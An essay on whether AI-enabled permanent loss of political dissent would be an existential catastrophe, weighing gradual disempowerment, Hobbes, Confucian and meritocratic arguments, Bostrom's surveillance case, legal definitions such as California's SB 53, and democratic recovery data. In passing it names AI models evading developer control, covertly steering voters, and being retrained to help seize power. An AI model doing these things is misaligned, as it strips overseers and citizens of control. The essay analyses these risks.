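Others who take lock-in seriously are also unsure of it. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could decide humanity's long-run future. He agrees that technology could eliminate most sources of change, from ageing to natural disasters, but sees no particular reason for it to eliminate competition between societies. A government in complete control at home could still face an attack from abroad. Competition might end if the first country to develop advanced AI gained a technological lead of several centuries, or if the great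 powers divided up the available territory and kept to that agreement.

But continued competition wouldn't necessarily preserve self-government. In one of Karnofsky's scenarios, competition fills the galaxy with beings that do little except pursue resources, because less driven beings lose out. Nobody would have chosen that world or been able to vote against it, so it would fit Ord's undesired type.

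*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a first step that doesn't require global dominance. Leaders with loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could rely on far fewer human supporters. This is more plausible than a million-year regime, and it could greatly damage self-government in one country, but the argument doesn't show that the damage would be permanent or worldwide.

### States that no longer need their citizens

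The arguments of Caplan and of Finnveden and colleagues both depend on someone wanting to hold on to power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence without a tyrant or a machine rebellion. They say that governments, markets and cultures now serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work to function. They think we underrate the second reason because these systems have always needed human work.

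For states, the argument starts from their dependence on citizens. Citizens pay taxes, so a government has an interest in keeping them educated and productive. They staff the army and the police, so a government can't mistreat its soldiers' families too badly, and individual soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. They also staff the courts and government offices, where they have some discretion in applying the rules. Even a totalitarian state needs people to run its security service. Kulveit and colleagues add that the need for an educated workforce and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations.

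AI could supply all of this instead. Governments would adopt it because it is cheaper and doesn't take bribes, and because a country that refused might fall behind its rivals. Crime might fall and public services improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones. The state could predict unrest and stop it early, so protest would lose its force as a last resort. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, since people might be richer than ever while their influence kept shrinking. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their basic needs.

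Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice they are losing influence and use what they have left, a remedy in one area can cause a loss in another. Suppose that AI takes most jobs, and voters get the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. The voters are no longer poor, but they now depend on the government for money, when it used to depend on them for taxes. If they ask it to protect their culture from machine-made propaganda, it gains power over what they read. This is the most original part of the argument, and it explains how people could end up powerless through a series of sensible decisions.

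The argument is weaker on permanence. The comparison with oil states supports only a tendency. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that democratic institutions can outlast the state's dependence on its citizens that helped produce them. AI could also help citizens read legislation, check budgets and organise. Kulveit and colleagues would say that these tools give citizens no leverage over a state that no longer needs them. That seems right about bargaining power, but elections don't work only through bargaining. If officials, or the machines that replace them, treat a vote as binding, voters can get their way without being useful to anybody. Whether the loss becomes permanent therefore depends on who controls the machines that carry out the result.

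### Mistakes that nobody can find

Even if a worldwide regime without dissent lasted, it would satisfy the third premise only if it were also much worse than the futures it displaced, and a regime with good values might not be. The usual reply is that we do not know which of our values are good. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of powerful AI systems trained in the 1960s. Those systems would have absorbed moral defects that many people at the time saw no problem with, and might have carried them into the future. Most people in the 1960s would have said their values were good, and we have no reason to think ours are the first without serious faults.

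Losing dissent could be worse than adopting any single bad policy. Suppose an unjust law has a 2% chance of being repealed each year because its victims and their allies keep objecting. It will last 50 years on average. If they stop objecting and the chance falls to zero, the law will last as long as the regime does. The same will happen to every other mistake the society is making, including those nobody has yet identified.

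Mill made a similar point about particular doctrines, but a permanent loss of dissent would be more serious. In his interview with Fitch, Ord says that societies mostly learn by trial and error, and that in politics people find the will to change when they see how bad things have become. An existential catastrophe allows no second attempt. Ord hopes that humanity will first make itself safe and then spend perhaps centuries on what he calls the Long Reflection, a public conversation about what to do with its future. That conversation could not happen if nobody disagreed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a more immediate loss. If people's beliefs came almost entirely from whichever AI systems they used, humanity would be less able to discuss how to reduce the existential risks from AI.

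Moral uncertainty is also a reason to keep some things fixed. Dissent has sometimes made societies worse, since fascists and communists began as dissenters, and a society that left everything open could argue itself into a bad lock-in. That is why Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may be necessary. Moral uncertainty supports entrenching the means of correction, such as free speech and removable governments, much more clearly than entrenching any view about how people should live. It is a good argument against ending dissent, but it assumes that dissent is how the mistakes would come to light. A regime that sincerely looked for its own moral errors, with AI systems to help, might find some of them without any human opponents, though its subjects would have to trust it to act on what it found.

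### A world that people like

It is easy to argue that an enforced dystopia is a catastrophe, because its inhabitants would agree. The inhabitants of a desired dystopia would not, so anyone who calls their world a catastrophe must rely on some theory of what is valuable. *Democratising Risk* objects to any definition of existential risk as a loss of value, on the grounds that it ties the whole field to one group's values, and most people do not share the values that have dominated the field. The chapter recommends studying the risks of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which kinds of society are good.

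Neither classical utilitarianism nor a view concerned mainly with preventing suffering values dissent in itself. According to the EA Forum entry, classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, might have to call a world a dystopia even if everyone in it lived as well as the most privileged people do today. Such a world could be fully democratic and still lose most of the attainable value, because it would fall so far short of the greatest possible happiness. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might see nothing wrong with Bostrom's world of unconscious machines.

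*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats biological survival, civilisational capacity and meaningful agency as separate aspects of a future that need not be measured on the same scale. A contented world without dissent could do very well on survival and capacity but badly on agency. Pettit would call that a grave loss because nobody in that world would be free, whereas a hedonist would judge it only by the pleasure and pain people felt.

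Defenders of the catastrophe view can avoid choosing between these theories by appealing to moral uncertainty. They need only hold that some theories of value are better than others, that we might be wrong about which, and that people in a world without dissent would lose the chance to find out. I expect many hedonists to accept this, because people who settled on the wrong theory of pleasure would miss out on pleasure. The argument will not persuade someone who thinks that only what people want is good, if the people in that world want what they have.

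The reply shows that ending dissent forever would be a reckless bet, but not that the bet would be lost, because the contented world might have got its values right by luck. Under the expected-value definition that Greaves discusses, a bad enough bet can count as a catastrophe when people make it. If a catastrophe requires an actual loss of most of the future's value, it remains unclear whether the contented world is one.

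### How reports and AI companies treat the risk

Safety researchers have listed this danger for several years. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) included value lock-in among eight speculative hazards, giving the example of regimes that use surveillance and censorship to enforce narrow values. 80,000 Hours cites a research agenda by Allan Dafoe that names robust totalitarianism as one of four sources of catastrophic risk from AI. But 80,000 Hours ranks work on stable totalitarianism below its top priorities, partly because it knows of fewer good opportunities to help.

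Official reports categorize these risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists loss of control under malfunctions and defines it as AI operating outside anyone's control. It says current systems can't yet do this but are improving in relevant areas. A regime with perfectly loyal machines would not meet that definition, since somebody would be in control. The report's systemic risks include harm to people's ability to make informed choices and act on them, which is closer to the concern about dissent. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), written for the United Nations, makes human rights, information and democracy one of its seven domains. At its launch, according to UN News (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the further AI advances without shared rules, the less say people and governments will have in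 the outcome. Listing risks under these headings does not imply that a loss of democratic control would be existential, and neither does Guterres's warning.

AI companies differ too. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework dealt with severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A loss of self-government without bloodshed or economic damage would not reach that threshold. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closer to the concern of Kulveit and colleagues. It forbids the models to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, on the grounds that such seizures used to need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. The models' refusal is meant to replace that check. It would last only as long as whoever trained the models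 wanted them to refuse, and a government that had taken over the company could train them to obey.

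## The case that a stable, low-conflict society is a benefit

Dissent can expose a society's mistakes, but it can also help start a war. Someone who has lived through a war may see low political conflict as an achievement, whatever a country's people gave up for it. Defenders of strong government, Confucian philosophers, researchers worried about weapons that anyone could build, and political scientists who study how voters feel about one another have all given reasons to want less conflict, though they do not all mean the same kind of conflict.

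### Order before liberty

Thomas Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* (1651) in exile in Paris during the English civil wars. Without a government, he argued, nobody is safe, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. A farmer who wants only his own field cannot tell which neighbours plan to take it, so his safest course may be to attack them first. They reason the same way about him. Fighting can therefore break out among people who would all prefer peace. Hobbes thought the fighting would end only if they all gave up the right to judge threats for themselves and let a sovereign judge for them.

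Hobbes extended the sovereign's power to opinion. He argued that people act on what they believe, so whoever is responsible for peace must decide which doctrines are safe to teach and who examines books before publication. Subjects might suffer under such a ruler, but Hobbes thought the worst any government does to its people as a whole is slight next to the miseries of civil war.

John Locke objected in 1689 that defenders of absolute monarchy expected people to guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. Hobbes's sovereign was still vulnerable, because subjects owed him obedience only while he could protect them, and his soldiers were subjects too. A ruler with loyal machines would not have that vulnerability. Hobbes's comparison of absolute rule with anarchy also leaves out countries that have kept the peace for generations with a legal opposition. The danger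 of anarchy justifies a government strong enough to stop a war, but it justifies licensing books only if open disagreement tends to cause war.

Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist, made a version of the argument that does not need an absolute ruler. *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) tried to explain why so many countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America had coups and riots as they modernised. Huntington summed up the answer in three ratios:

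- Social mobilisation ÷ economic development = social frustration
- Social frustration ÷ opportunities for mobility = political participation
- Political participation ÷ political institutionalisation = political instability

Nobody can measure these quantities well enough to divide them. The reasoning is that as people move to cities, learn to read and find out how others live, their wants outgrow what the economy can supply. If they cannot get ahead by changing jobs or moving, they turn to politics. Without parties and courts that can handle their demands, each group uses whatever power it has: the rich pay bribes, students riot and soldiers stage coups.

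The last ratio falls if participation falls, but it can also fall because institutions grow stronger, and Huntington put much of his hope in parties able to absorb new participants. As a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out, warnings like his that poor countries cannot easily establish democracy are about timing and leave open whether democracy is desirable. They don't support a permanent absence of dissent. But they may now apply even in a rich democracy, where an agency that receives a million machine-written comments faces more participation than its institutions can handle.

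### Harmony and sameness

Confucian thinkers also prize social peace, but the classical texts warn against seeking it by agreeing with whoever is in charge. In the *Zuo Commentary*, an early Chinese chronicle, a duke of Qi remarks in 522 BCE that a certain courtier is in harmony with him. The minister Yan Ying answers that the courtier is merely the same as the duke. He compares harmony (*he*) to a soup in which the cook balances vinegar, salt and plums against the fish and meat, and sameness (*tong*) to seasoning water with more water. A good minister, he says, points out the faults in a plan the duke favours so that the plan improves, whereas this courtier says yes whenever the duke does. In the *Analects*, Confucius makes this a matter of character: exemplary people harmonise without becoming the same, while petty people become the same without harmonising.

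Ministers had a duty to remonstrate, or tell the ruler what he was doing wrong. When a student asked how to serve a lord, Confucius said not to deceive him but to oppose him openly. Later dynasties appointed officials to do this. The *Zuo Commentary* also shows some tolerance for ordinary critics. When people in the state of Zheng gathered in the village schools and complained about the government, somebody proposed closing the schools. The chief minister, Zichan, refused. He said he would do what the critics liked, change what they disliked and treat them as his teachers, because stopping their talk would be like damming a river, which does more damage when it breaks through.

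A Confucian can therefore want a low-conflict society and still object to the policed country, and may also worry about sameness in the contented one.

But remonstrance provides dissent without contestability, because the minister must speak and nothing forces the ruler to listen. In the 1560s, the Ming official Hai Rui accused the Jiajing emperor of neglecting his duties and was imprisoned for it until the emperor died. Zichan's critics fared better, but they depended on his good sense just as Pettit's slave depends on a master's kindness.

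The best-known defender of these ideas in English is Daniel Bell, a Canadian political theorist who taught in mainland China for many years. In *Assessing China's Political System*, Bell (2017) defines harmony as peaceful relations and respect for diversity, and argues that it has much deeper roots in China than the ideal of individual autonomy. The ideal of harmony has also changed how he argues. He tries first to keep relations harmonious, according to the University of Hong Kong (2026), where he now works, and he told Wang Wenwen of the *Global Times* (2026) that the resulting trust makes debate more constructive. The Chinese government has used the word less carefully. After Hu Jintao's leadership made a "harmonious society" its slogan, internet users adopted "harmonised" as a joking term for censored.

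### Choosing rulers by ability and virtue

Political meritocracy means choosing rulers by tested ability and virtue instead of by competitive election. Bell's defense of it in *The China Model* (2015) begins by criticizing elections. According to the summary in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that most voters know little about politics, that the very rich have too much influence, and that competition for office encourages smear campaigns and partisanship. He also objects that voters decide matters such as climate policy for foreigners and future generations, who have no vote. Bell argues that being a fair procedure is not enough to justify voting, since flipping a coin is also fair and we reject it because we care about results. He wrote in China-US Focus that his aim is simply to "desacralize" one person, one vote.

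Bell's alternative has elections at the local level, experiments in the middle, and selection by examination, past performance and peer review at the top. He describes how the Communist Party's Organization Department, which selects China's leaders, chose its own secretary general. Candidates were nominated, took written and oral exams, had their performance and character inspected, and then needed the support of eight of twelve ministers. Leaders who rise this way have years of experience in lower office and don't have to spend their time raising money and repeating the same speech. Bell adds that the quality of leaders matters more during rapid change, and mentions AI. In *Author's Response*, a later reply to critics, Bell (2026) points out that China has not gone to war since 1979 and that 800 million people have escaped poverty, at least partly because of able officials.

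Hardly any of this requires silencing people. Bell considers free speech, public consultation and local elections compatible with meritocracy at the top. He would rule out choosing the highest leaders by one person, one vote, and in the book he also rules out organisations that explicitly challenge the party's rule. To show that people accept the system, he proposed a referendum to approve it for perhaps fifty years. After Britain voted to leave the European Union, he suggested that voters might have to pass a multiple-choice test first. People in such a system could criticise their rulers but would still lack self-government, because they could hardly ever replace them.

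Bell thinks meritocracy needs one-party rule, because few people would train for decades if an election could make their training useless. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, who shares many of his criticisms of democracy, replies that such people need only find worthwhile work while their party is out of power, as American politicians can. If that is right, Bell could have much of what he wants without abolishing opposition.

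Bell does not recommend his model to everyone. He argues that it suits a large country with a long meritocratic tradition and popular support for the ideal, and he would not want Italy or Canada to give up elections. He hopes that the two systems will go on competing for the world's approval, so his argument does not support locking in either one worldwide. The evidence for popular support is a weak point, because Bell cites surveys that show it but elsewhere in the same reply agrees with a critic that carefully controlled polls cannot prove that Chinese people endorse their political system.

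### Bell and Zhang on who judges merit

*Which Political System Is Appropriate for China?* (Bell and Zhang, 2025) continues an argument that Bell and Zhang Qianfan, a legal scholar at Peking University, began in 2012. Both interpret the Confucian tradition and care how political systems work in practice. Zhang argues that electoral democracy is, overall, the best way to achieve good government and prevent the abuse of power. He therefore sees elections as a form of political meritocracy and rejects the choice between democracy and meritocracy. Bell agrees that people once introduced elections as a meritocratic check on choosing leaders by lot, which is more purely democratic because it gives everyone an equal chance. But he thinks examinations and a record in lower office are a better check.

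They ask in their introduction whether the virtuous few in government or the many people it is supposed to serve should define merit. In Bell's system, officials assess other officials for intellect, emotional intelligence and virtue. Zhang's claim that elections achieve merit makes most sense if the public is the judge. Who judges matters in a case like the Three Gorges Dam, the world's largest hydropower project, which displaced more than 1.4 million people, according to Mang in *Political Meritocracy and Its Betrayal*. Superiors might promote an official who finished such a project on time, while people in the flooded villages might vote against that official.

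Letting officials define merit also makes it hard to check whether they have it. Research has suggested that loyalty and patronage count for more at high levels of Chinese government. In 2017 Bell replied that this might be a sign of meritocracy working well, since leaders with many allies get things done. By 2026 he was praising the middle levels because ability counts for more there than loyalty to official ideology. Almost any promotion can be defended as meritocratic if both loyalty and its absence can be signs of merit.

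Bell accuses Zhang of combining pessimism about human nature with utopian political theory. The pessimism fits Zhang's concern about the abuse of power, because if people generally misuse power, nobody should hold it without answering to the people it affects. Bell is less hopeful about voters but more hopeful about officials, whom he thinks moral education and shared rituals can make less selfish. Zhang has to explain how flawed people can vote responsibly, with some thought for the community's long-term interest, and Bell has to explain how they can govern responsibly. Bell's problem seems harder to me, because voters can reverse a bad choice in a few years, while a bad ruler may control the procedure for his own removal. Bell could answer that voters in a country with nuclear weapons may not get the chance to reverse a bad choice.

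The two systems differ most in how they hold officials accountable. Zhang relies on elections to restrain them. Bell argues that voters in a democracy can remove corrupt politicians and keep the system, but that corruption discredits a system that claims to select virtuous leaders. He concludes that those leaders have a strong reason to fight corruption, and offers China's huge anti-corruption campaign as evidence. The incentive is real, but the leaders still decide whom to investigate.

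Bell also complains that Zhang compares the worst of Chinese politics with the best that elections could achieve. Bell wants to compare ideals with ideals, or China's practice with that of large countries at a similar level of development.

### Whether meritocracy turns oppressive

In ChinaFile's *The Problem With the China Model*, the political scientist Andrew Nathan argues that Bell treats the faults of elections as part of their design, but those of the Chinese system as failures to live up to an ideal. Nathan's main objection is that power becomes abusive when nothing independent checks it, even if the people who hold it were well chosen. He adds that the psychological biases Bell finds in voters also affect leaders, perhaps more so when they hear no public criticism.

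Mang, a political philosopher, argues that meritocracy without a strong commitment to democracy tends towards oppression. He builds on Berlin's account of how dictators exploited the idea of liberty by claiming to know what people would want if they were truly free, then forcing them to live that way. Rulers can misuse the idea of merit in a similar way. If they really are wiser and better than everyone else, their opponents must be obstructing the common good, and suppressing them can look like a public service. Mang calls this the betrayal of meritocracy, because such rulers usually promise that everybody will benefit. He asks what the Uyghurs whom China has sent to "reeducation" camps would say about China's success.

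Mang acknowledges that Bell wants a less oppressive state and the rule of law. Mang's cases, which include China and the Khmer Rouge, show that rulers have killed and imprisoned people in the name of a better future, but not how often meritocracies end this way. Singapore looks like a counterexample. Bell agrees with one of his critics that it moved from a rigid, authoritarian meritocracy to a much more open society because its citizens demanded one. But Singapore had inherited British-style elections, so this change also fits what Mang would predict of a meritocracy that keeps some commitment to democracy.

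Even a meritocracy that avoids oppression may be less peaceful than it looks. *What's wrong with the idea of letting virtuous elites rule?* argues that protesters in a democracy can go home once they have public sympathy and wait for the next election, whereas people under a Confucian meritocracy depend on the goodwill of the elite and may turn to violence if they stop trusting them. Bell had conceded part of this in 2017, writing that corruption is a deadly threat to China's system because it lacks elections as a safety valve. Such a country could have fewer quarrels in most years but a higher risk of collapse. Anyone who values order for Hobbes's reasons should count that risk against it.

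By 2026 Bell accepted that China had become more repressive. As a dean at Shandong University in 2022, he had seen the university enforce lockdowns that he thought were clearly bound to fail. He blames the growing repression on the return of Marxist ideology and on American efforts to curb China's rise, which strengthen the security forces. He also blames the anti-corruption campaign, because purging millions of officials has given the leaders many enemies to fear. Yao, a critic, objected that meritocracy has no mechanism to stop a charismatic leader from becoming a tyrant. Bell replied that China's leadership is still collective in principle, but admitted that we are not sure how it works. He expects more openness when a younger generation takes over, but he still opposes elections for top leaders because they may bring inexperienced populists to power.

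These replies explain the repression but give citizens no way to end it. Bell reports that his discussion with his critics could not appear in mainland China under present conditions. Citizens must wait for better leaders, and Bell's hopes depend on open-minded officials rising through the ranks. If a government replaced those officials with AI, that new generation of leaders might never come to power.

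### Watching everyone to stop a few

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes a case for control that does not depend on wise rulers. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need scarce materials and large factories, but physicists could not have known that in advance. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery.

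He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He describes this as a condition in which states cannot reliably prevent individuals from doing things that nearly everybody condemns, the world cannot reliably solve problems that require all states to cooperate, and human motives vary enough that a few people want destruction even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade.

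Ordinary policing would not be enough. If one person in ten million would use such a weapon, a world of eight billion would contain 800 such people. If the police independently stopped each attacker with 99% reliability, about eight would still succeed. Even at 99.99%, there would be roughly an 8% chance that at least one would succeed.

Bostrom therefore describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers look at anything suspicious. He does not recommend building it now, and he warns that better surveillance and global governance could also help a tyranny. He also considers slowing dangerous research, which would require less surveillance if only a few laboratories could do the work.

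Nobody knows whether some future technology will be so destructive that only mass surveillance could contain it. If one is, Bostrom's argument for surveillance is very strong, because people killed in an engineered pandemic lose self-government too. That argument is for preventing mass murder, and a system could in principle flag someone assembling a pathogen and ignore someone organizing a political party. But it would record both, and its operators could start looking for political organizers without installing new cameras. Moscow's metro facial recognition system, for example, began as a way to pay fares. Bostrom's argument therefore supports surveillance only with some protection against the people who run it, such as citizens who can expose and remove them.

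### Hostility without much disagreement

Political conflict is far more often contempt than violence. In *Affect, Not Ideology* (2012), Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes compared surveys of Americans from 1960 and 2010. In the first, about 5% said they would be displeased if their child married a supporter of the other party. In the second, about a third of Democrats and half of Republicans said they would be unhappy about it. Political scientists call this dislike of the other side as people affective polarisation, and it can grow faster than disagreement about policy.

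Some political conflict comes from mistaken beliefs about who belongs to each party. Ahler and Sood, in *The Parties in Our Heads* (2018), found that Americans thought 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when about 2% did, and that 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when about 6% were. People who learned the true figures felt less distant from the other party.

Advocates of depolarisation argue that this hostility damages democracy without improving decisions. People who despise their opponents learn little from them, and voters who think the other party would ruin the country have a reason to keep a corrupt politician from their own party. Less hostility could make rulers easier to replace. The evidence for this is mixed. Voelkel, Chu and colleagues (2023) found that treatments that reduced Americans' dislike of the other party did not reliably reduce their support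 for undemocratic practices.

Calls for calm can also protect injustice. Writing from jail in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, Martin Luther King criticised white moderates who preferred "a negative peace which is the absence of tension" to justice. His campaign made many people angrier before it changed the law. Most advocates of depolarisation could accept this, because they want people to argue without hatred, much as Mouffe wanted enemies to become adversaries. AI mediators might help people do that, if they don't also narrow the range of views.

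### What each argument justifies

Someone could accept every one of these arguments and still want a loud, critical public.

| Argument | What it gives reason to reduce | What it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Civil war, and doctrines that the sovereign thinks may cause it | Resistance to save one's own life |
| Huntington | Violence by groups that institutions cannot absorb | Mass participation, once institutions are strong |
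| Confucian harmony | Hostility, and also flattery of rulers | Criticism of rulers |
| Bell | Electoral competition for the highest offices | Free speech and local elections |
| Bostrom | Individuals' ability to cause mass destruction | Political opposition |
| Depolarisation | Contempt between opponents | Disagreement about policy |

Only Hobbes defends a general power to suppress dissent, and he defends it as a means to peace. If AI reduced violence or contempt while leaving an opposition free to organise and win office, society would gain most of what the others want without losing any self-government. Bell asks for a real sacrifice of self-government, but only from particular countries and for a limited term. A permanent, worldwide end to dissent would need a stronger defence than any of these writers offers. Its defenders would have to show that lasting peace is impossible without it,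 and that the rulers who enforced it would not become the greater danger.

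## The case that it is a grave harm but not a catastrophe

Someone can think the loss of dissent is indefensible and still object to calling it a catastrophe. On this view, a government that uses AI to silence its opponents commits a serious political wrong that justifies lawsuits, sanctions and protests, but the word "catastrophe" means mass death, vast destruction or irreversible loss.

Part of the argument is that governments cannot treat every grave wrong as a catastrophe, because when they believe one is coming they spend more, act faster and override ordinary rules. A government convinced that pluralism was about to collapse might also respond badly, for example by banning the parties it blamed. Caplan worried that a grave danger could persuade people to give up their freedom, and a political danger could have the same effect.

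The other part of the argument is that a people that loses its elections can win them back, whereas death is permanent. Spain held free elections in 1977, after almost four decades of Franco's rule, though this did nothing for the people he had executed. Someone who relies on this argument should agree with Ord that a permanent world dictatorship would be a catastrophe. They would disagree with him about how likely such a regime is, and perhaps about whether one that might still fall counts as a catastrophe.

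### Where the law draws the line

American state laws on advanced AI come close to the narrow view. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The statute, as Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces it, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. (A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.) The model must also do one of three things:

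- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form, and harm the model did not materially contribute to. It also excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government".

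New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same thresholds, routes and exclusions in its current text (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026). The version the legislature first passed would have counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer was a "substantial factor" in it, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. Amendments removed that test, which made it easier to link a harm to a developer.

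The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, according to the chairs who drafted it (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The types of "systemic risk" that developers must consider include risks to fundamental rights and to the well-being of society, with harm to democratic processes as one example (ALLAI, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that developers must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

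The first three resemble the routes in California's law, but the fourth has no counterpart there. If a chatbot covertly steered millions of voters towards one party without injuring anyone, that could count as a systemic risk under the European code but not as a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

The code does not describe manipulation as a catastrophe, though. Developers who follow it assess manipulation alongside biological weapons, but it does not treat the two as equally bad. This supports the narrow view because it shows that a harm can receive serious legal attention without being called a catastrophe.

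### Reasons for a narrow definition

Deaths, injuries and property damage are comparatively easy to count. Hospitals and insurers keep records, and a court can decide whether an incident injured 40 people or 60. Nobody keeps a similar record of lost dissent, and people may dissent little because they have few complaints. Political scientists do score countries on how democratic they are, so a law could in principle use a fall in such a score as a threshold. But someone would still have to show that a particular model caused the fall, when the country might also have had a recession, a war scare and a new owner for its largest newspaper.

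A narrow definition is also easier to enforce. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), enforcing the law will depend on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. The group wants stronger rules, but this reliance on outside reports is also a reason to define the harm clearly. It would be much easier for an employee to report that a model gave someone instructions for making a pathogen than to report that it was making a country's politics more uniform. Narrow laws may also be easier to pass. A California Assembly committee described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

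Another argument for excluding the loss of pluralism from "catastrophic risk" is political neutrality. People of every party want to prevent a mass poisoning, but they disagree about whether a rule against misinformation protects democracy or suppresses dissent. California's attorney general, an elected politician, can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks the law. If "catastrophic risk" included the loss of pluralism, the attorney general could use a law meant to protect dissent to reduce it, by pressuring a company over how its models discuss the next election.

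This is the best of the three reasons, because better measurement would not remove it. But it applies mainly to laws that let officials judge political content. A law could instead limit what officials may do, for example by requiring a warrant before the police use a model to search for protest organisers.

### When the government is the cause

Critics usually object that the narrow definition deliberately leaves out harm done by a government. The exclusion for lawful federal activity seems to confirm this, but California probably included that exclusion because American states generally cannot regulate the federal government's own operations.

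Removing the exclusion would not change much. Suppose the policed country's government uses a frontier model to find likely organisers. Nobody dies, no property is destroyed, and the model does what its user wants. If the police later shot 60 people dead at a protest, the deaths would pass the threshold, but the case would still fit none of the three routes, because people were supervising and the model had not escaped anyone's control. The exclusion would matter in a rarer case, such as a federal force of armed machines that killed protesters with nobody supervising it. Even then, the exclusion would apply only if the killing was lawful, although a government with no opposition could change the law first.

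The requirement of a single incident excludes even more cases. It rules out the contented country, which lost its opposition over forty years, because no one day in that period would count as the incident.

Europe's broader list only partly solves this problem. The code places duties on companies that develop models, so it does not restrict how a government treats its opponents. The AI Act restricts some police uses of AI, but it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and governments often describe surveillance of opponents as national security.

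Defenders of the narrow definition can say that constitutions, courts and election laws exist to restrain governments, so a statute about AI developers doesn't have to. That is a fair defence of SB 53, but it also means that the law's threshold is not a judgement about which harms are worst. The threshold would cover a cyberattack that seriously injured 51 people but could exclude a country of 300 million people losing the power to remove its rulers. Anyone arguing that the loss of this power falls short of catastrophe therefore needs an argument other than the statute, and the obvious one is that countries recover from such losses.

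### How often countries have recovered

The most systematic evidence comes from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which uses ratings by thousands of experts to score countries from 0 to 1 on an Electoral Democracy Index. The index follows Dahl's account of polyarchy: officials chosen in free and fair elections, votes for all adults, free speech, alternative sources of information and freedom to organise.

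Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, used this index to find every episode of autocratisation since 1900 that a country had reversed. An episode begins when the index falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and the total fall must be at least 0.10. The episode counts as a "democratic turnaround" if a rise totalling at least 0.10 starts within five years of the end of the decline. They chose five years partly because most countries hold an election in that time.

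One study found 98 turnarounds among 204 finished episodes of democratic decline between 1900 and 2022, or 48%. From the mid-1990s onwards, the share was 32 out of 46, or 70%. The average turnaround took nine years, with about three of decline, more than two of stagnation and nearly four of recovery. In 93% of turnarounds, the country ended up roughly as democratic as before or more so. Nord (2025) gives a slightly higher share for 1900 to 2023, with 102 turnarounds in 198 episodes.

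The 70% figure is much better than most people would guess from the news, but the method makes it look more hopeful than it is. It excludes 40 episodes that were still going on in 2022. Long declines are more likely than short ones to be unfinished, so the finished group contains too many quick recoveries. If none of the 40 turned around, the recent share would be 32 out of 86, or 37%. The true figure is probably between 37% and 70%.

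A turnaround also does not always restore self-government. Of the 98 turnarounds, 54 began in autocracies and 48 ended in autocracies. The V-Dem Institute's *U-turns* (2025) gives more relevant figures for countries that had democracy to lose. It counts 99 episodes that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. Democracy broke down in roughly 80% of them, and about half of the countries where it broke down soon regained it.

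Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) are more pessimistic. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, they looked at countries that had returned to democracy after an authoritarian period. About 82% of these recoveries before 1994 lasted at least five years, but nearly 90% of those since then have not. They identify only two recent recoveries that lasted that long, in Mali and Malawi, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

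They give three reasons why democracy is hard to restore. The old regime's judges and officials stay in place, as they did in Poland, where the Constitutional Tribunal obstructed the government elected in 2023. Opposition leaders who win office find that they want to keep the powers they had promised to give up. Foreign governments also support democracy with less money and diplomatic pressure than they once did.

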